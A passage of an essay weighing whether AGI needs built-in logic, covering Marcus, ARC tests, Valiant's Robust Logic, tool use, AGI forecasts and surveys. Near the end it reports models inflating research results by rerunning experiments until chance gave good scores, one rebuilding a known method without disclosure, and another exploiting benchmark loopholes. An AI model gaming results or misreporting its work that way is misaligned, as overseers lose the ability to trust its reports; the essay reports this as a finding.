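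Over these two years, AI systems used formal logic less for reasoning and more for checking. People who think AI needs built-in logic can reply that these systems still combine a neural network with a logical system.

### Is a learned hybrid still a hybrid?

In *Deep Learning Alone Isn't Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus defined a hybrid as any system that uses both symbols and neural networks. He was replying to LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning, who had argued that networks might learn to manipulate symbols. He objected that how a system came to work is a different question from how it works now, and that "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid".

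By this definition, a language model that calls a solver or runs its own code is also a hybrid, and Marcus has cited such models as support for his view. He has a point, since companies that once hoped to do everything with networks now routinely connect them to interpreters, in which people specified exactly what each command does. Sol could rarely solve the larger hidden circuits without an interpreter.

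But the definition is too broad to support the design claim. If learned symbols count, a network with symbol-like circuits such as those found in Llama 3 may already be a hybrid, even without tools. Marcus thought it unlikely, but not impossible, that networks would learn symbol manipulation without any of it built in. He sorted systems into those with symbol manipulation "installed at the factory", those that can learn it, and those that can't learn it reliably. He put the deep learning systems of the time in the last group, partly because a leading model struggled to multiply four-digit numbers.

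Marcus also argued that building in a little symbol manipulation would make learning more efficient. He compared it to convolution, a constraint LeCun built into image-recognition networks that lets them learn from far fewer pictures. This is a better argument for built-in logic than the definition, and the mathematics results don't refute it, since a child doesn't need millions of practice proofs. But it is an argument that built-in logic would help, not that AGI requires it.

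### Searching for programs

François Chollet designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system learns something new. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet expected progress to come from combining deep learning with program search, in which a system tries many short programs and keeps those that reproduce all the examples.

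A rule might combine operations such as "reflect left to right" and "turn red squares blue". With ten possible operations, there are 100 two-step programs but a million six-step programs. A network can make the search manageable by recognising which operations look relevant. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write about 8,000 programs for each puzzle and selected among them by running them on the examples. This method solved about half of a public set of puzzles from the first version. Most of the 8,000 programs were wrong, so the method depended on the interpreter that ran them.

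*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best entry in Kaggle's 2025 contest on the second version, ARC-AGI-2, scored 24 per cent at 20 cents per puzzle. Every puzzle had been solved by at least two ordinary people. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models had reached 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The scores aren't directly comparable, because contest entries had a small computing budget and faced a different set of puzzles. Still, an ordinary commercial model had nearly solved a test that was supposed to need more than deep learning.

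ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games that come without instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how Astra turned the games into rules and invented a compact notation for them. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each command is the colour of a moving part. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. An earlier model, Claude Opus 5, had also translated games into algebraic notation, which The Decoder says researchers hadn't seen a model do before.

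Chollet and Marcus can fairly say they expected success to involve something like symbols. But nobody gave Astra this notation, so its play supports the learned reasoning view more than the built-in logic view. The notation was also not enough by itself. Astra scored at most 62.7 per cent when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but 99.9 per cent when it could also keep its hidden reasoning from one move to the next.

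In a third arrangement, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then three more to handle combat, predict the patrols, and compare its predictions with what happened. This is close to the combination Chollet had in mind, except that the model itself decided to use programs and wrote them. ARC Prize doesn't regard any of these scores as proof of AGI, because the games are small and predictable and have fixed goals.

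### Rules that are mostly true

Leslie Valiant, a Turing Award winner who founded much of the theory of machine learning, makes a different case for logic. He thinks this theory explains why language models write fluent text but gives no comparable reason to trust that the text is true. His system, Robust Logic, learns rules from examples and then draws conclusions from them in a principled way.

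Valiant (2026), in *Enhanced and Efficient Reasoning in Large Learning Models*, illustrates this with a story in which Bob insults Joe, Sue likes Joe, and Sue takes revenge on Bob. A system might learn this rule:

*For all x and z, if there exists a y whom x insulted and z likes, then z takes revenge on x.*

It has the same quantifiers as the argument about Socrates, but it only has to be right most of the time. The full version lists several possible reasons for revenge, so it also predicts fairly well when revenge *won't* happen.

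Learned rules still accumulate errors when they are given a logical form. If each rule is wrong in a known share of cases, the chance that a chain of rules goes wrong is at most the sum of those shares. Two rules that are each 90 per cent accurate therefore give a conclusion that is at least 80 per cent reliable, provided that the new cases resemble the training examples. Unlike multiplying the accuracies, this works even if the errors aren't independent. But the guaranteed reliability falls to zero after ten such rules, and to 50 per cent after 50 steps with rules that are 99 per cent accurate.

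Valiant's 2026 proposal is to add this kind of structure to language models without replacing them. Before training, a program would analyse each text and attach extra tokens to the names:

| Name | Extra tokens |
|---|---|
| Bob | does the insulting |
| Joe | is insulted, is liked |
| Sue | does the liking |

To apply the rule, a model would only have to check for four tokens in the right places. Valiant proves that a learner can find rules of this kind in a reasonable time. He also expects the tokens to help a model learn from a single instruction, because it wouldn't need thousands of similar sentences to work out what the instruction means. If he is right, the method could help make corrections last, since models now often need many documents to absorb one fact.

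The simple code in the table doesn't always show who likes whom. If the story adds that Ann likes Tom, the tokens mark both Ann and Sue as liking someone and both Joe and Tom as being liked, without pairing them. The model could then wrongly predict that Ann will avenge Joe.

This is a moderate form of built-in logic, because designers would choose how to represent relations but the model would learn the rules. It isn't clear that language models need such a code. McCoy and colleagues found that trained models already link words to their roles, without any added tokens. Valiant's code might still make learning more efficient or conclusions more reliable. Training two otherwise identical models, one on ordinary text and one on the coded version, could test this.

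### Does a tool belong to the mind that uses it?

People who doubt the hybrid argument often say that a tool anyone can call isn't part of the mind that calls it. An accountant uses a spreadsheet, for example, but her brain doesn't contain one. On this view, Sol's use of a code interpreter isn't evidence that Sol's mind has logic built in.

If the reply is right, what a model can do with a tool should depend heavily on the model's own ability. Anthropic tested several Claude models on reading unusual charts, with and without tools for running code and cropping images.

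| Model | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.0% | 75.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.6% | 83.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 36.0% | 85.2% |

On this test the tools mattered much more than the model. Opus 4.8 with tools did twice as well as Mythos 5 without them. The models differed more on another test, where they had to write code for a three-dimensional object shown in pictures. Tools raised Opus 4.8's score from 0.28 to 0.52 and Opus 5's from 0.37 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match. Tools made little difference to Opus 5's results on questions about long documents.

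The results show that models need tools for some work, but not that the models lack logic. Much of the benefit on charts may have come from enlarging and measuring parts of the image, which is more like using a magnifying glass than like doing logic.

Whether the tool is optional also matters. The reply fails for AlphaGeometry 2 because the engine produced the proof, so the system couldn't work without it. Astra, by contrast, chose which programs to write for the maze game. People had built the interpreter to carry out instructions exactly, but had put no rules about guards or patrols into it.

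Chollet makes a similar distinction for his tests. He told The Decoder that systems may use general settings available to every customer, but not software that was designed for the benchmark or contains knowledge of its format. By that standard, a code interpreter would count as part of the system, but a solver that people wrote for ARC puzzles would not.

Philosophers might also reject the reply. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if he always has it with him and trusts it as readily as his memory. A permanently connected code interpreter could qualify on the same grounds. Marcus would then be right to call the whole system a hybrid, but an accountant who relies on a spreadsheet in the same way would also be a hybrid.

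In a fair comparison of human and model ability, a model may use paper and computers for long calculations, as people do. Some jobs then require the interpreter, but people and models have access to the same one, so it can't explain any difference between them.

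## How has the disagreement shaped forecasts of AGI?

Forecasts of AGI depend on what the forecaster thinks today's systems lack, and people who disagree about logic disagree about that too. If AGI needs logical machinery that nobody has invented, its date depends on when somebody invents that machinery. If networks can learn to reason, the date depends on computing power, data and training methods, which forecasters can measure and extrapolate. If recognising patterns and taking corrections is enough, larger networks might get there without any special training in reasoning.

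### From a view to a date

If researchers have a 4 per cent chance each year of finding a missing idea, they have a better than one-in-ten chance of finding it within three years and an even chance within 17. If they haven't found it after ten years, they still need another 17 for an even chance, because the yearly chance hasn't changed. So the built-in logic view implies that the date of AGI is hard to predict, but not that it is far off.

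Someone who thinks networks can learn to reason will look for a trend instead. A popular one comes from METR, which measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gives these figures:

| Year | Model | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
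| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 6 hours |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours |

If AGI arrives when the METR time horizon reaches 2,000 hours, roughly a working year, the horizon must grow to 167 times that of Opus 4.6. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. Reaching 2,000 hours would take 2.2 years at the tenfold rate and 4.7 years at the threefold rate. The essay predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing spending, but still argues that the current rate suggests a median of three years to AGI.

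I made up the 2,000-hour figure for this calculation, and nobody knows the right number or whether there is one.

 METR's tasks are also mostly software work, and a worker who fails half the time isn't much of a worker.

The sufficiency view, that pattern recognition corrected by language is enough, has tended to go with early forecasts of AGI. Hampshire College's lecture *Artificial General Intelligence* discusses computer scientist Andrew Ng's 2016 rule that AI can probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. If a fire commander's decisions are mostly quick judgments of this kind, the rule covers a lot of skilled work. But the sufficiency view also relies on corrections in words, so its forecasts may depend on when AI can retain those corrections. In a 2025 essay, Dwarkesh Patel complained of having to teach his model afresh in every session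 and guessed that AI would learn on the job as well as a person by about 2032.

Most forecasters aren't certain which view is right, but they can estimate the chance of AGI in each case and weight the two by how likely it is that AGI needs an idea nobody has had. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the deadline is the end of 2041 and that engineers have an 80 per cent chance of building AGI by then if it needs no new idea. If it does need one, somebody has to find it within ten years, to leave five for the engineering. If the chance of finding it is 4 per cent a year, the chance of finding it in time is 1 − 0.96^10, or about 34 per cent. Multiplying that by 80 per cent for the engineering gives about a 27 per cent chance of AGI by the deadline.

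*chance of AGI by 2041 = (1 − p) × 80% + p × 27%*

| Probability that AGI needs a new idea | Chance of AGI by 2041 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 32% |
| 40% | 59% |
| 10% | 75% |

Moving from the top row to the bottom row, with every other assumption unchanged, more than doubles the estimated chance of AGI by 2041.

An estimate like this is too low if it omits a route. A forecaster who considered only the route through a new idea would get 27 per cent, and could lower the figure further by listing more requirements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One of his examples is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Even odds at each stage gave Trump a chance of about 2 per cent, but he won the nomination. Defenders of the method reply that a couple of bad cases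 don't show that it usually misleads.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In 2017 Constantin forecast that strong AI, if it came within a century, would need a major conceptual breakthrough and not just larger or better versions of existing deep learning. Nobody has built AGI, so the forecast is still open. How well it has held up so far depends on what counts as a breakthrough. Google researchers published the transformer four months after her essay. If that counts, the breakthrough came almost at once, and the forecast gave no reason to expect a long wait.

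The transformer looks more like an improvement on existing networks, though. Translation networks had used attention since 2014, and the Google team mainly removed the recurrent layers around it. Reasoning models add reinforcement learning, which is decades older, and the main new finding was how well it worked on a strong base model.

METR's figures are inconclusive. They rose eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, tenfold from GPT-4 to o1 (the first reasoning model), and ninefold from o1 to GPT-5.2, so the rise to o1 wasn't unusually large. But in the LessWrong essay's analysis of METR's revised data, growth is faster from 2024 on. Developers may also have needed a new method just to maintain the earlier pace.

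Constantin's forecast may yet come true, but probably not for the reason she gave, since networks learned simple concepts before researchers understood how.

Marcus suggested in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that deep learning might be approaching a wall, and in March 2022 he published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 the next month and released ChatGPT in November. If Marcus meant that deep learning would soon stop improving, he was clearly wrong. METR's estimate of the length of tasks that AI models can complete grew about 1,400-fold between GPT-3.5 and Opus 4.6. Marcus can defend the narrower claim that making networks bigger won't by itself make them reliable. That claim has held up better, since developers went on to add reinforcement learning and code interpreters.

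He also made a forecast that people can score. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that by 2029 AI would not manage three of these five things:

- follow the plot of a film
- answer questions about a novel
- cook in an unfamiliar kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from an ordinary description
- turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

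Musk didn't take the bet. After the Riemann proof, with its 17 million lines of Lean, AI looks likely to meet the bet's mathematics condition well before 2029. The kitchen condition, which has little to do with logic, may take the longest to meet.

In 2022 image generators often muddled prompts with several objects, for example by giving one object's hat to another. Alexander made a bet with a reader called Vitor, who doubted that bigger models would fix this. Alexander would win if by June 2025 a generator got at least three of five odd scenes completely right, with ten tries at each. One scene was a stained-glass picture of a woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder holding a key. He announced victory after three months, but took it back after professional image raters found mistakes. In 2025 the judge ruled that he had won.

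The bet tested something close to variable binding, and the sceptic lost. But the standard was lenient, because one good picture in ten was enough. Companies had also changed how their image generators worked in the meantime, so the result doesn't show that size alone solved the problem.

Also in 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, put the chance of AGI by 2043 at 20 per cent. It offered $500,000 for an analysis that moved its estimate down to 10 per cent or up to 45. One entrant argued for zero, based on symbolic reasoning. The entrant argued that a network that writes the programming language Python either contains an equivalent of Python's exact rules, which makes it only another symbolic system, or is mimicking such a system. On this view, mimicry would achieve a lot where there are plenty of examples to learn from, but it would fall short in planning and creative work.

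This uses Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument to forecast when AGI will arrive, which the argument can't support. They were trying to explain human thought. A network that had learned to implement a symbol system might be a disappointing theory of the mind, but it could still do a person's job. The entrant also gave little reason to think that mimicry must fall short of AGI.

The entrant's examples are also outdated. The entrant claimed that language models couldn't reliably identify what "it" refers to in "The dog chased the cat but it tripped and fell". A reader tried this sentence and a similar one on GPT-3, five times each, and all ten answers were right. GPT-3 did worse when asked whether the claims that the moon is green cheese and that cows chew cud together imply that the moon is green cheese. They do, whatever the moon is made of, but GPT-3 kept answering that the moon isn't made of cheese.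 Even when the reader asked for a step-by-step explanation, GPT-3 was right a little less than half the time. People make the same kind of mistake when they judge an argument by whether they believe its conclusion.

### What the surveys asked

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) received 475 responses to a survey for its report on the future of AI research. About two thirds of respondents worked mainly in universities, and about a fifth were students. According to the report, 76 per cent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

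Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* presented the survey result as a verdict on large language models. The phrase "current AI approaches" is broader and could include symbolic and hybrid systems. A respondent who thought AGI needed better memory but no logic could have given the same answer as Marcus.

AAAI also asked what minimum percentage of symbolic AI techniques is needed to reach human-level reasoning. Of those who answered, 61.8 per cent said at least half, including 24.8 per cent who said three quarters or more, while 38.2 per cent said a quarter or less. Only slightly over 55 per cent of respondents chose to answer questions on reasoning, so these figures represent about 260 people. Their estimates are for human-level reasoning, which isn't the same as AGI.

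It is also hard to know what "half" would mean. In AlphaProof, a neural network proposes steps and a proof assistant carries them out, and there is no agreed way to measure what percentage of the system is symbolic. Only 23.7 per cent of respondents thought that a process had to use a formal system and a solver to count as reasoning. Many respondents therefore wanted a large share of symbolic techniques without thinking that reasoning has to be formal.

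Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who helped organise the report, told Live Science that he doubts scale is enough because developers are training large circuits, and a circuit has to be enormous to represent a concept even approximately. He said this is because a circuit works like a glorified lookup table with gaps, and cited as evidence that ordinary players can beat "superhuman" Go programs by exploiting the gaps. His point about circuits resembles the theorems about a single pass through a network. It applies less well to a model that writes a chain of thought, since the model runs its circuit again for every token.

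AAAI's panel worked between summer 2024 and spring 2025, just as the first reasoning models were coming out. Live Science wrote at the time that new releases seemed to be stagnating and that GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* reports that in a larger survey, from 2023, almost 3,000 AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance of AI doing all human work better and more cheaply by 2047. A year earlier, a smaller group had put that date at 2060. But when the organisers of the 2023 survey asked when every occupation would be fully automatable, the date was 2116. Because a change of wording moved the forecast by 69 years, it would be unwise to infer much about the dispute over logic from any of these dates.

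### Obstacles in late 2026

Many forecasters now watch whether AI can do AI research, because that could speed up everything else. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed researchers about the obstacles. They expected AI to take over engineering before it could generate ideas, and named reasoning, novelty and reliability as the main difficulties.

Two years later the research group Epoch AI tested this directly by giving GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, a form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its own mistakes. Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, or 15 per cent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real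 improvement, and the figure in the longer report by Owen (2026) is 2 per cent.

Both models inflated their reported results by repeating nearly identical training runs until chance produced a good score, which Fable 5 described in its notes as fishing. Their transcripts show that they recognised this would inflate their scores. They carried on anyway, so the failure was not one of deduction.

The human method was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding it, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but stopped after several experiments gave discouraging results. Neither fully matched the original, so the models had trouble carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. The test covers only one invention, and the models might have done better on another.

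AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues for longer timelines on the grounds that most tests use narrow tasks with easily checked answers, and much of research isn't like that. In its own test, agents had six days to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors rejected both results.

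Models do better when they have a clear target. Fable cut the record time for training a small image-recognition network from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds, according to *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming*, although some of its other apparent gains came from exploiting loopholes in the rules. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol handled the later training of a smaller model, Luna, by itself from a fairly vague prompt. You would expect this pattern from reinforcement learning, which needs a way to score answers.

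Many lists of obstacles also included learning from experience, though it may not stay on them long. One was the list that The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* took from AAAI's report, which also named planning, memory and causal reasoning. In July, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported that models learned nothing from repeatedly playing the complex game Earthborne Rangers. In October, Epoch AI banned one overpowered card after GPT-6 Astra used it to get perfect scores in more than half its attempts. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reported that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.2 then became the first models to improve substantially over ten games, almost as much as people do, though ten games is far less experience than six months in a job.

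Ordinary work also remains difficult for AI models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

People who expect AGI soon point to the speed of change. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. A month later, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative. By November, METR researchers were finding progress rapid and harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

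Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects an automated AI researcher by 2028. The forecasting company FutureSearch (2026) is more cautious about a related question. In October it gave about a 30 per cent chance that Google DeepMind would report by the end of 2027 that one of its models had crossed DeepMind's threshold for automating or greatly accelerating AI research.
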